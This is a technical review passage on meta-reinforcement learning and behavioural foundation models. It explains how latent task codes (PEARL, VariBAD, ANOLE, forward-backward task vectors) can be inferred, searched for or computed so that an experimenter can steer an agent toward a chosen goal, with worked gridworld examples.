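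The correct belief does not depend on which policy gathered the evidence, so Humplik and colleagues could also train the belief network on trials stored from earlier policies. The network may still do worse on experience from the current policy. They reduced this gap with an information bottleneck, which adds noise and a KL penalty to an internal layer.

They tried four kinds of label:

- **A task description,** such as the position of the goal or the payoff probability of each lever.
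- **An expert's action,** which is what an agent trained on that one task would do next.
- **A task index,** which only says which training task this is.
- **A task embedding,** a vector that another policy learned beforehand while training with access to the index.

The policy takes as input the belief network's penultimate layer, the last set of internal values before the output, rather than the predicted label. This layer is larger than the label and contains more information about the belief. A predicted goal position may be only two numbers, and a predicted index refers only to training tasks. The paper mentions, without giving numbers, that samples from the belief worked less well in early tests. As in VariBAD, the policy's losses do not train the belief network.

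The policy often also has its own recurrent memory, which reads the whole trajectory. This memory helps while the belief network is still poor, and some tasks require it. It also gives the policy a second source of task information, so fixing only the belief features might leave some of that information free to change.

### What the labels bought

Humplik and colleagues generally trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 new ones. In a bandit problem with 20 levers and 100 pulls, agents with a belief network did better than an RL²-style agent without one. Labels giving each lever's payoff probability worked best, but labels identifying only the best lever were still better than none.

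Four harder task families had sparse or noisy rewards. In one, a cheetah had to find an unknown target speed. In two others, a rolling ball and a four-legged robot each had to find a target on a semicircle. In the fourth, a ball had to find a point in a square, where the chance of a reward was at most one half even at the target. The agent whose belief network learned from task descriptions outperformed every agent that did not learn from them in all four families.

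The most demanding test was Numpad. The agent rolls a ball over a 3×3 grid of tiles and must visit up to four neighbouring tiles in a hidden order. Tiles light up while the order is right, and all the lights go out after a mistake. The agent earns +1 the first time it completes each longer part of the sequence, and after finding the whole sequence it can repeat it for more reward. It must remember its longest success and its failed attempts to extend that success, some of which happened more than 100 steps earlier. During training the agent saw a random part of the sequence, but in the tests it saw none of it.

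There are 704 possible sequences, and the agents trained on 90% of them. All four kinds of label helped, and task descriptions helped most. Expert actions and task embeddings led to more overfitting. Even with over 600 training tasks, the agents did not fully generalise to the rest.

Training a separate belief network also worked better than adding the same prediction loss to the policy and critic. This supports separating inference from action, at least in this environment, but it doesn't show that the agent kept them separate, because the policy had its own memory and could have used it to infer the task.

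The belief network's output was easy to interpret. Once the agent had found that the first two tiles in the sequence were the lower left corner and the middle of the bottom row, the network put its probability for the third tile on the neighbours of those two. It had learned that sequences run through adjacent tiles. However, it could not express every belief exactly, because it gave a separate distribution for each of the four positions. If the only sequences still possible were 1-2-3-6 and 1-4-5-6, its output would also give probability to 1-2-5-6.

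VariBAD and the belief network are closely related. Zintgraf and colleagues' released code includes an option to train VariBAD's latent on task descriptions or indices instead of rewards.

### Does explicit inference raise returns?

The 2019 results suggested that agents do better when a separate loss teaches them to infer the task, but later comparisons weakened that conclusion. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (partially observed problems), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argued that earlier researchers had compared their own methods with badly built recurrent agents. Ni and colleagues gave the policy and the critic separate memories, chose a better learning algorithm, and tuned how much history the agent read. The resulting agent beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

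Most of those environments were not meta-learning problems. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* that VariBAD was the only specialised meta-learning agent in the comparison, and that the recurrent agents had received extra tuning. On four locomotion families, the recurrent agent had won on one, roughly tied on one and clearly lost on two.

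Their own study gave every method the same tuning budget and found that a plain recurrent agent was often weak but became strong with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The agent's recurrent memory generates the weights of its policy, and the whole system is trained on reward alone. They compared this agent with several that inferred the task explicitly, including a version of VariBAD that also had a hypernetwork.

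The recurrent hypernetwork did best on three gridworlds. One was meant to put it at a disadvantage by showing the goal only briefly at the start of each episode, so that the agent had to learn to remember the goal while training on reward alone. The hypernetwork also did best by a wide margin when a cheetah or an ant had to find its direction, and it beat VariBAD on a long memory task in Minecraft. But on the walker, whose dynamics vary in 65 parameters, one task-inference agent learned faster and another reached a slightly higher final return. Most of these results are averages of only three training runs, so the small differences mean little.

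Beck and colleagues also added a task-inference loss to their recurrent agents in the gridworld, and it lowered returns in every version they tried. An explicit latent may therefore reduce performance if the same network is trained on both losses. This is another reason for the separation in VariBAD and in Humplik and colleagues' agent.

The evidence is stronger for one part of the explicit designs, an encoder that ignores the order of transitions, as PEARL's does. Beck and Vuorio (2024) found in *SplAgger* that this property helps even without any task-inference loss, though order-sensitive memory was also useful in some conditions. Their agent combines order-invariant and order-sensitive memory and outperformed all the baselines they tested on continuous control and memory tasks.

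Work on the largest agents has continued to use the implicit approach. Hoppmann and Scholz trace memory-based agents from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system that adapts to new tasks in context, using its memory of recent events. The later agents also had more computation and better training curricula, so this history is not a controlled test of the implicit approach.

Explicit inference also fails when the learned codes cannot represent a new task, according to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Agents that adapt by updating their weights can usually still learn such a task, though less efficiently. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that the encoder would form a wrong belief about the task, and that the policy would also be unable to interpret a belief unlike those it had trained on.

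### The three designs compared

High returns are therefore a weak argument for an explicit latent today. For an experimenter who wants to steer an agent, the better argument is that an explicit latent gives access to the agent's belief. Kuo and colleagues showed that a recurrent agent can earn near-optimal returns while its belief is hard to find or overwrite. The three explicit designs offer different amounts of access, because a separate loss determines what the latent encodes and the policy may read a sample, a distribution or a hidden layer.

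| Design | What trains the latent | What the policy reads besides the state | Can one decode the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | The critic's errors, with a penalty for departing from a fixed prior | One sampled task code | Not directly, as there is no decoder |
| VariBAD | Prediction of past and future rewards, and optionally next states, with a penalty for departing from the previous belief | The mean and variance of the belief over m | Yes, as predicted rewards, though these can be wrong where agents seldom go |
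| Belief network of Humplik and colleagues | Prediction of a task description, expert action, task index or task embedding | The penultimate layer of the belief network, often with a separate recurrent memory | Yes with task descriptions; an index identifies only training tasks, and an expert action does not specify a goal |

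## Finding the code for a chosen goal from experience, known parts or preferences

Before clamping the latent, an experimenter has to know which value, or code, represents the chosen goal. Training in PEARL and VariBAD does not tie particular dimensions of the latent to particular features of the task, so the experimenter cannot identify the code by reading its numbers. Instead, they can infer it from experience, combine codes for known parts of a task, or ask someone to compare behaviours.

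### Experience from the right task, or rewritten to match it

If the chosen goal belongs to a training task, the experimenter can copy that task's code. In the gridworld, the experimenter puts the real goal in the bottom right corner, lets VariBAD find it, and saves the ten numbers of its belief once they settle. With PEARL, the experimenter encodes transitions stored for the task and saves the mean of the resulting belief, which avoids the randomness of a single draw. The policy was trained on codes like these, so it should respond to them properly. However, this method requires an environment that has already rewarded the chosen goal.

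Rewriting the context removes that requirement. Suppose an agent walked to the bottom right corner while the goal was in the top left. The experimenter changes the recorded reward for reaching the bottom right corner from −0.1 to +1, and changes any reward at the top left to −0.1. Given the edited record, the encoder should infer that the goal is at the bottom right. This is legitimate because the correct belief depends only on the transitions.

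*Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) uses this procedure with PEARL. They replace each reward in a trajectory with the reward another task would have given, encode the result, and condition the policy on the code. They used it to share experience between tasks during training, not to steer a finished agent. The procedure needs a reward function that can score stored transitions, but relabelling also worked well in their tests when they learned this function from data.

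The choice of transitions also matters. If the stored path never reaches the bottom right corner, the edited record contains only penalties and rules out only the cells on the path. A useful record has to distinguish the chosen goal from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to be a successful attempt. Wan and colleagues give the example of a robot at the centre of a square whose four corners are the possible goals, where each task has a penalty zone near its own goal. A trajectory that hovered over one of these zones had a return of −58 under the matching task and −20 under the other three. It was good evidence for the matching task despite being a poor attempt at it, because no other task would have penalised the robot there.

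To detect such cases, they encoded the relabelled trajectory and used PEARL's critic to estimate the return the agent would get with the resulting code. The estimate was −756 for the matching task and between −931 and −1,015 for the others. An experimenter could rank candidate contexts in the same way, but this would not confirm that a code represents the chosen goal. The critic also takes the code as input, so if the code represents the wrong task, the critic estimates the return in that task.

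All the transitions in a rewritten context must also have rewards from the same task, as Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) explain in *Hindsight Task Relabelling*. In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, where the agent is told its goal, one can relabel each transition with a different goal that the agent happened to reach. But a meta-learning encoder estimates one task from many transitions, so a mixture of goals gives it evidence that no single task could have produced. They therefore relabelled whole batches for one task at a time. This let them train PEARL on tasks that reward only success, with results comparable to training on an easier, denser reward. They too relabelled experience only during training.

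Even a consistent rewritten context may be unlike those the encoder was trained on, and PEARL does worse with context that its current policy did not collect. A record in which the agent steps onto a rewarded cell and then leaves is unusual, because trained agents stay at the goal. An episode in which the agent went to the chosen place and stayed there would be safer to use. PEARL's early episodes are a likely source, because in them the agent often acts on a wrong code.

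### Searching with a decoder

An agent with a decoder, such as VariBAD, offers a way to find a code without any stored experience. The experimenter writes down the reward that the chosen goal would give in a range of states and searches for the code whose predicted rewards come closest:

m* = argmin over m of Σ [r̂(s; m) − r_goal(s)]²

Here r̂(s; m) is the decoder's prediction for state s under the code m, and r_goal(s) is the chosen reward. In the gridworld, the sum runs over 25 cells, with a target of +1 for the bottom right corner and −0.1 for the others. Gradient descent adjusts the five numbers in m and keeps the network's weights fixed. VariBAD's policy also takes five variances as input, which the experimenter could copy from a belief that had settled after the agent found a goal.

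A good match does not guarantee that the policy will respond correctly. The decoder can be wrong about places that agents rarely visited in training. The search can also end at a code that gives the right predictions but is unlike any the policy trained on. Starting from the code of a similar training task and penalising distance from it would reduce this risk.

The closest published method is MIER, from Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*. MIER has no encoder. It has a model that predicts rewards and next states from the state, the action and a latent vector φ, which has five dimensions in their experiments. To identify a task, the agent collects a few hundred transitions and then takes gradient steps on φ alone:

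φ_new = φ − α · ∇_φ E[−log p(s′, r | s, a; φ)]

Each step moves φ in the direction that makes the observed rewards and next states more probable, and α sets the step size. The policy then takes the new φ as input.

On standard tasks within the training range, MIER did as well as or better than the best earlier methods, including PEARL. Mendonca and colleagues also tested it outside that range, training a cheetah on target speeds up to 1.5 m/s and testing it at 2.5 to 3 m/s, and training an ant on directions from three quarters of a circle and testing it on the remaining quarter. Returns fell as tasks moved further from the training range but stayed above PEARL's. Mendonca and colleagues warn that in such cases the adapted φ may also be unlike those the policy was trained on. They therefore trained the policy further on relabelled experience, which improved returns. This changes the policy's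 weights, so the intervention is no longer on the latent alone.

MIER therefore shows that a code found by gradient search can control a policy well, at least when the policy was trained on codes found in the same way. VariBAD's policy was trained on beliefs from its encoder, so the result may not hold for VariBAD. MIER also fitted φ to rewards from the actual environment. To steer the agent, an experimenter would have to fit φ to the chosen goal's rewards instead, which Mendonca and colleagues did not try. They measured success by the return in the task that φ had been fitted to.

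### Joining the codes of known parts

The methods so far treat a task as a single unit. If the designers know how their tasks vary, they can train the agent so that each aspect of the task has its own part of the code. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this with a modified version of PEARL. In the experiments, a task has two aspects, the goal and the physics, and every training task has a label for each, such as "goal 7, physics 12". The labels only need to show which tasks share a goal or a physics setting.

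Wu and colleagues replace PEARL's single encoder with two that read the same context. One outputs a belief about the goal part of the code, and the other a belief about the physics part. The policy receives the two parts joined end to end. To keep goal and physics information separate, they also add a penalty that pulls together the codes of tasks with the same label. Without it, either encoder could encode anything that helps the critic. If goal 7 appears with ten different physics settings, the goal encoder should give nearly the same output for all ten.

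The penalty compares each new belief with a running average for its label. After each update, the average mean for a goal becomes

new average = 0.99 · old average + 0.01 · latest mean

and the variance follows the same rule. If the average is 1.0 and the latest mean is 1.5, the new average is 1.005. The influence of each value fades slowly, and after 100 updates it still has about 37% of its original weight. This smoothing turned out to be essential. When the researchers pulled each code towards the most recent one with the same label, the noise made training fail.

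After training, the agent has one stored average for every goal and one for every physics setting. To specify a new combination, the experimenter looks up the two averages and joins them. The agent does not need to explore, and nobody has to write a reward function for the new task. The method requires labels for all the training tasks, and each label in the new combination must have appeared in at least one of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes the aspects are independent.

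Their largest experiment used a simulated cheetah with 20 target speeds and 20 physics settings, which varied its mass, inertia, damping and friction. They trained on about half of the 400 combinations, chosen at random, and tested on the rest. They also built 225 tasks in which an ant had to reach a location, and 80 in which a robot arm had to insert a peg into a tilted hole.

They compared the joined codes with four alternatives:

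- an ordinary agent without a task code, trained on all the training tasks together;
- PEARL with a code drawn from its prior;
- PEARL after it had collected eight trajectories in the test task;
- their own agent with a code inferred from eight trajectories in the test task.

The joined codes gave the highest returns, averaged over five training runs. The comparison with PEARL was uneven, because the joined code contained the correct goal and physics, while PEARL had to discover them. The last comparison is more informative because it used the same kind of agent and changed only the source of the code. The stored averages still did better than inference from the test task. Wu and colleagues suggest that an average draws on evidence from the whole of training, whereas eight trajectories from one task may be misleading.

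The method also worked with fewer examples of each label. Each label appeared about ten times when training used half the cheetah tasks, and about twice when it used a tenth. Returns fell with a tenth of the tasks but stayed well above those from PEARL's prior.

Wu and colleagues ran a harder test on a real robot, whose physics matched none of the simulated settings. They trained the peg-insertion agent in simulation, where the hole could tilt by 5° in any of four directions. They then let the real robot collect experience with one tilt, kept the physics part of the inferred code, and combined it with the simulated averages for the other three tilts. They did this once for each of the four tilts. The robot succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts at tilts it had not tried in the real world.

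This is good evidence that an experimenter can set a code and obtain the intended behaviour. Since rewards cannot change a PEARL-style agent's behaviour while its code is fixed, a cheetah with the code for one speed would run the same way if the environment rewarded another. High return in the matching task is therefore also some evidence that the agent would pursue the code's goal when the environment rewards a different one.

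However, Wu and colleagues measured only return and success, and only in tasks that the joined code described correctly. Return summarises how well the cheetah matched its target speed but does not show whether it would recover that speed after a push. In the insertion tasks, the "goal" is a physical property of the hole, which the robot cannot observe directly. A code for a different tilt would give the robot wrong information about the hole and would probably jam the peg. Success in these tasks shows that the code can supply a missing fact, but not that it can redirect the robot to a new goal.

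### Choosing a code by asking for preferences

Sometimes a person can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot write a reward function or name the parts of the task. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE) for this case. The person picks the better trajectory in each of several pairs, and ANOLE keeps the code that best fits those choices.

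ANOLE trains a policy much as PEARL does but has no encoder. Each training task has its own mean and variance for a five-dimensional code, and training adjusts these numbers directly. A separate network, the preference predictor, learns which of two trajectories is better under a given code. It assigns a score to every state and action, adds up the scores along each trajectory, and converts the totals S₁ and S₂ into a probability:

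P(first is better) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)]

If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is about 0.88. The predictor learns from comparisons in the training tasks, where the true rewards show which trajectory is better. Its scores work rather like a reward decoder's output.

To find the code for a new goal, ANOLE draws a pool of candidates from the Gaussians of the training tasks, which keeps them close to codes the policy was trained on. It then collects preferences between pairs of trajectories. Each preference counts as a mismatch for every candidate under which the predictor ranked the other trajectory higher. ANOLE finally gives the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

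### How the search tolerates wrong answers

When every answer is correct, the best strategy is to ask questions that split the candidate codes in half and discard the codes that don't fit each answer. With this strategy, one wrong answer eliminates the right code for good. Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating the search as a Rényi–Ulam game, a guessing game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions and the other may give a limited number of false answers.

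Suppose ANOLE can ask K questions and allows for up to E wrong answers. A candidate with e mismatches can still be correct if at most E − e of the remaining answers are wrong. With n questions left, the number of ways this can happen is

volume = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, E − e)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The volume is zero once a candidate has more than E mismatches. The sum over all candidates, known as Berlekamp's volume, measures how much uncertainty remains. (The definition in the paper's main text uses the mismatch count from before the latest answer. The volumes add up correctly only with the updated count, which the proof in the appendix uses.)

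Each question splits the total volume between its two possible answers. ANOLE looks for a question that splits it as evenly as possible, so that either answer removes about half.

Suppose the gridworld has four candidate codes, whose goals are the top left corner, the top right corner, the bottom right corner and the centre, and the person wants the bottom right corner. With a limit of five questions and an allowance for one wrong answer, ANOLE starts each candidate with a volume of C(5, 0) + C(5, 1) = 6.

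The first question compares a path through both top corners with a path through the centre and the bottom right. The person should choose the second path but picks the first by mistake. The remaining answers are correct:

- In question 2, the person prefers a path through the top left and bottom right to one through the top right and centre.
- In question 3, the person prefers a path through the top right and bottom right to one that visits only the top left.
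- In question 4, the person prefers a path to the bottom right to one through both top corners.

| Stage | Top left | Top right | Bottom right | Centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 5 questions left | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| After question 1 (wrong answer) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| After question 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| After question 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After question 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

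The first answer lowers the volume of the bottom right corner from 6 to 1 but does not eliminate that corner. By the fourth answer, the corner is the only candidate with at most one mismatch, and one question remains. A search that discarded every mismatched candidate would have eliminated the right goal after the first question.

In their experiments, Ren and colleagues used ten questions and allowed for two wrong answers, so each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Ten perfect halvings can reduce a total volume of 1,024 to 1, so the pool can hold 18 candidates (1,024/56, rounded down). For each question, ANOLE drew 100 pairs of trajectories from stored experience and chose the pair that divided the volume most evenly.

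A pool of 18 candidates limits how precisely the person can specify a goal. If the candidates' directions were spread at random around a circle, correct answers would lead only to the closest one, which would be about 9.5° from the desired direction on average. A larger pool would contain closer matches, but searching it with the same tolerance for errors would require more questions.

### What the preference experiments found

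Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six families of simulated locomotion tasks. A program answered the questions by comparing the true returns of the two trajectories and reversed each answer with 20% probability. The agent received no rewards in the test tasks.

ANOLE outperformed both a search that discarded mismatched candidates and the same agent with randomly chosen questions. It also outperformed two versions of PEARL with an encoder that took the preferences as input, one of which had trained with 20% wrong answers. The agent with random questions beat both PEARL versions too. Much of ANOLE's advantage over PEARL therefore came from comparing explicit candidates, and choosing the questions carefully added to it.

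When all the answers were correct, the simpler discarding search matched ANOLE. Wrong answers lowered the returns of both, but the discarding search lost much more. Some loss is to be expected even with ANOLE, because it allows for only two errors. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is about a 32% chance of more than two errors in ten answers. When the program made mistakes mainly in close comparisons, it made very few, and the methods performed about equally well. ANOLE's error tolerance is therefore most useful against careless mistakes.

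The researchers also ran trials with human answers on three task families: a cheetah moving forward or backward, an ant moving forward or backward, and an ant moving in a given direction. Each family had 20 runs of ten questions. The participant saw the two paths on a flat plot with an arrow for the assigned direction. The error rate was 6.2%, and returns were higher than with the 20% error rate. At 6.2%, the chance of more than two errors in ten answers is only about 2%. But the questions were unusually easy, because the arrow showed the participant exactly what to look for. A person with only a rough idea of the desired gait would probably make more mistakes.

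ANOLE comes closer to steering than the other experiments so far, because the information about the goal came entirely from outside the environment. But Ren and colleagues again measured only return under the assigned goal. They did not have the environment reward a competing goal, or test whether the agent would find a new route when the usual one was blocked. They also varied only the reward function, so ANOLE cannot yet handle changes in the dynamics.

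Preferences can also redirect an agent without a latent code. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) use preferences to adapt a reward model trained on earlier tasks, then train a new policy on the adapted rewards. With ten earlier tasks, their method learned new robot-arm tasks from about a twentieth of the preference answers a previous method used. This approach isn't limited to goals that an existing policy can already pursue, but each new goal requires further training. It also doesn't show whether the old policy stored its goal separately.

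Later work has looked for better candidates than random draws. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot's policy on a range of task parameters. A few candidates are generated from a description in words, and a person ranks the resulting behaviours to refine the choice. *TacStyle* (2026) uses relative requests, such as folding something "more tightly". A language model chooses a new latent style, the robot folds with it, and the system records the style it achieved. Comparing the achieved style with the request tests a code more directly than measuring return does. The strongest baseline, which passed the words straight to the policy, folded much the same way when asked for "more tightly" and "more loosely".

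### Codes from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also specify the goal. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), an encoder turns several demonstrations into a task embedding, and a second network predicts an action from the current state and that embedding. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in these predictions. Training requires demonstrations and examples of correct actions for many tasks, but afterwards the encoder can compute the embedding for a new set of demonstrations in one pass.

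Most recent work on codes from demonstrations uses behavioural foundation models. These are agents that learn from reward-free experience to pursue many possible reward functions, with a policy that reads a code called a task vector. In the common forward-backward design, a network B turns each state into a vector. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* gives a simple rule for a demonstration with states s₁ to sₙ:

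z = [B(s₁) + … + B(sₙ)] / n

This is the task vector for a reward given for visiting the demonstrated states. The rule ignores the order of the states, so it suits a demonstration of a pose or a steady gait better than one where the order matters. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) also warns that a model trained on data with poor coverage tends to collapse to a few policies. No choice of z can then recover the missing behaviours.

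Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, start from this average and, without changing the model's weights, search for the task vector whose policy best reproduces the demonstrator's actions. With four demonstrations for each of 12 simulated locomotion tasks, the search took about a minute per task. Two methods that trained a separate policy for each task took more than five hours and earned much lower returns at normal or moderately altered body weights.

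The basic search did badly when the physics changed after training, so Agrawal and colleagues developed versions that prepare for unfavourable changes. While searching for a task vector, these versions give more weight to the demonstrated states where the policy imitates worst, up to a set limit. The resulting vectors took five to ten minutes to find and performed better when gravity, friction or motor strength changed. A higher limit gave more protection against such changes but slightly lower returns under normal conditions.

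Two features of these experiments make them weaker evidence for steering by human demonstration. First, a pretrained behavioural foundation model produced the demonstrations, so some task vector could probably reproduce them closely, whereas a person's movements might match none of the behaviours the model had learned. Second, the search matched actions in the demonstrated states, and the test measured average return. A code can succeed at both without representing the demonstrator's goal, because the policy might behave quite differently in states the demonstrations never reached.

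An experimenter can also supply evidence about the goal while the agent acts. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), the policy stays fixed while the agent chooses a task vector at each step, observes the reward, and uses it to choose the next vector. The agent looks for vectors that will help it learn more about the reward function without losing much return, so it needs fewer reward labels. If a person supplied labels for a chosen goal, the experimenter could freeze the vector once it had settled. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also keeps the policy fixed, but improves the vector from reward samples without further interaction.

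In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of inference makes behavioural foundation models direct competitors of meta-reinforcement learning. In a gridworld with randomly coloured cells, they found that such models could adapt to new reward functions within six episodes when the layout stayed fixed. This ability collapsed when they trained the models on several layouts, because the task vector described the reward but not the layout. Adding a separate estimate of the dynamics, learned from the agent's recent experience, recovered much of the lost performance. The combined system, MetaBFM, matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on familiar reward functions and also generalised to ones outside the training set. Because the two inputs are separate, an experimenter could fix the task vector and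 still let the agent update its estimate of the dynamics.

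## Computing the code from a reward function or a written instruction

For some agents, a person can use a formula or a trained network to compute the code vector z directly from a reward function, a set of scored states or a sentence. These agents are related to PEARL and VariBAD and keep the policy π(a | s, z), but they don't infer the task online, so z stays fixed while the agent acts. An experimenter who clamps z is therefore using them as their designers intended.

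Most of these agents come from zero-shot reinforcement learning, which aims to produce a behaviour instantly from a description of the reward function (*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly*, 2025). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes methods that fine-tune or plan once the reward is known, because both can produce policies that the agent did not already have. Zero-shot agents therefore suit steering experiments, since only z changes between goals. Most of the methods assume the same dynamics as in training, although *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) mentions an extension to changing dynamics.

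### Rewards as weighted sums of features

A behavioural foundation model trains without rewards, so it needs a way to represent goals that people will choose only later. The usual solution describes each state s with d numbers, its features φ(s), and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of them:

r_z(s) = φ(s) · z

The task vector z holds the weight on each feature. If a walking robot's features were its forward speed and body height, z = (1, 0) would reward running and z = (0, −1) would reward crouching. In practice, a network learns the features, and they may not have such clear meanings.

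During training, the algorithm draws many random values of z and trains the policy to earn as much as it can under each reward r_z. PEARL's codes come to represent whatever helps the critic, but here z specifies a reward function by definition. (Whether that makes it a stored goal is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

Learning each of these policies from scratch would take far too long. The shortcut is the successor measure, which describes where a policy goes, regardless of what it earns there. For a policy π that starts by taking action a in state s, it is

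M(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s, a, π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. To get the expected return under any reward function, one multiplies the visits to each state by its reward and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′), summed over all states s′

A gridworld agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit is two moves from cell g. It passes through cell c on the way and then stays at g. Its successor measure is 1 for c and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for g. If the reward is +1 at g and −0.1 in every other cell, the return is 9 − 0.1 = 8.9. If the reward is instead +1 at c and −0.1 in every other cell, the same policy has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Computing the second return requires no new experience, because the successor measure depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the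 reward.

The successor features ψ(s, a, z) are the expected discounted sum of the features φ after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z. The expected return under r_z is ψ(s, a, z) · z, and in each state the policy takes the action that maximizes this value.

Once a person has chosen a reward function r, least squares finds the weights that fit it best across the stored states:

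z_r = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s) · z)²] = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ · E[φ(s) r(s)]

The code z_r is computed by ordinary linear regression of the reward on the features. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) explain in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that the policy for z_r is optimal if training was perfect and the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

That leaves the choice of features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing them separately by learning them together with the successor measure. Their forward-backward design trains two networks, F and B, so that

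M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

where M belongs to the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the stored data. F represents where the agent will go from s, and B represents the ways of reaching s′. The policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Substituting the factorisation into the formula for Q shows which z to use:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · E[B(s) r(s)]

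If z = E[B(s) r(s)], the right-hand side becomes F(s, a, z) · z, the quantity the policy already maximises. In every state, the policy therefore takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, so it is optimal. This z is also the least-squares code for the features E[BBᵀ]⁻¹B, so the two formulas agree.

Some goals don't need an average. To reach a single state g, one can set z = B(g). To also avoid certain states, one multiplies their B vectors by a constant that sets the penalty for entering them, then subtracts the result from B(g). In the gridworld, an experimenter could send the agent to the bottom right corner and keep it out of the centre by evaluating B twice and subtracting once.

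Touati and colleagues tested the approach on 13 simulated control tasks. With good training data, the forward-backward agent scored 85% as high as agents trained on each task's reward with the same data. Successor features performed well with some choices of φ and erratically with others.

### A reward that no code can express

The restriction to weighted sums can make an agent miss a very simple goal. Suppose an agent moves along a line of ten cells, x = 0 to 9, and can step left, step right or stay. Its features are the constant 1 and its position x. A person wants it to go to the cell x = 5, so the reward is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Averaged over the ten cells, the two parts of the least-squares formula are

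E[φφᵀ] = [[1, 4.5], [4.5, 28.5]]  and  E[φr] = (0.1, 0.5)

and they give z ≈ (0.0727, 0.0061). The fitted reward is thus 0.0727 + 0.0061x, which is about 0.103 at x = 5 and 0.127 at x = 9. The policy for this z walks to x = 9 and stays there. If the person had chosen x = 4, the slope would have had the opposite sign, and the agent would have gone to x = 0.

No other z solves the problem. Every weighted sum of 1 and x is a straight line, so it is either flat or highest at one end. The agent therefore never trained on a reward that would teach it to stop at x = 5. Adding x² as a third feature would be enough in this case, because the fitted reward would then be highest at x = 5, at about 0.224, compared with 0.218 at x = 4. With ten features, one for each cell, z could represent any reward function exactly.

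Learned features have the same limit, though it is less obvious. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, but the represented rewards were blurred locally, so an agent might head for the right area without stopping at the exact spot.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation, which would remove this limit, needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. The gridworld has 25 × 5 = 125 such pairs, and a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values can always be arbitrarily wrong for some reward functions.

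They also found that training may fail to find a representation even when one exists. In an environment with three states and three actions, the forward-backward algorithm still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. The likely cause is that F and the policy depend on each other, so updating one changes the target for the other. Their simpler variant learns the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves that policy once for each z. It converged in the small environment and scored higher than the original in eight of ten benchmark domains, although several differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

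### Better codes than the least-squares one

On the line of ten cells, the agent has no policy for the chosen goal. In other cases it has a good policy, but least squares selects the code for a worse one. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues analyse how much return this mistake can cost. If r is the chosen reward and r̂ is the fitted one, then

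lost return ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

Here ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward at any state. ‖ΔM‖₁ is the total difference between the successor measures of the optimal policies for r and r̂, measured from the starting state where that difference is largest.

The proof compares the two policies under each reward. Under r̂, the policy for r̂ does at least as well as the policy for r. If it does worse under r, the loss must come from states where the two rewards differ and which the two policies visit at different rates.

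On the line, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a start at x = 5, the right policy stays there and makes 10 discounted visits to that cell. The policy for the fitted reward leaves at once and makes its 10 elsewhere. The difference in visits is 20 and the largest reward error is 0.897, so the bound on the loss is about 17.9, while the actual loss is 10. The bound is loose here, but it shows that errors in the fitted reward cause no loss if the agent still visits the right states.

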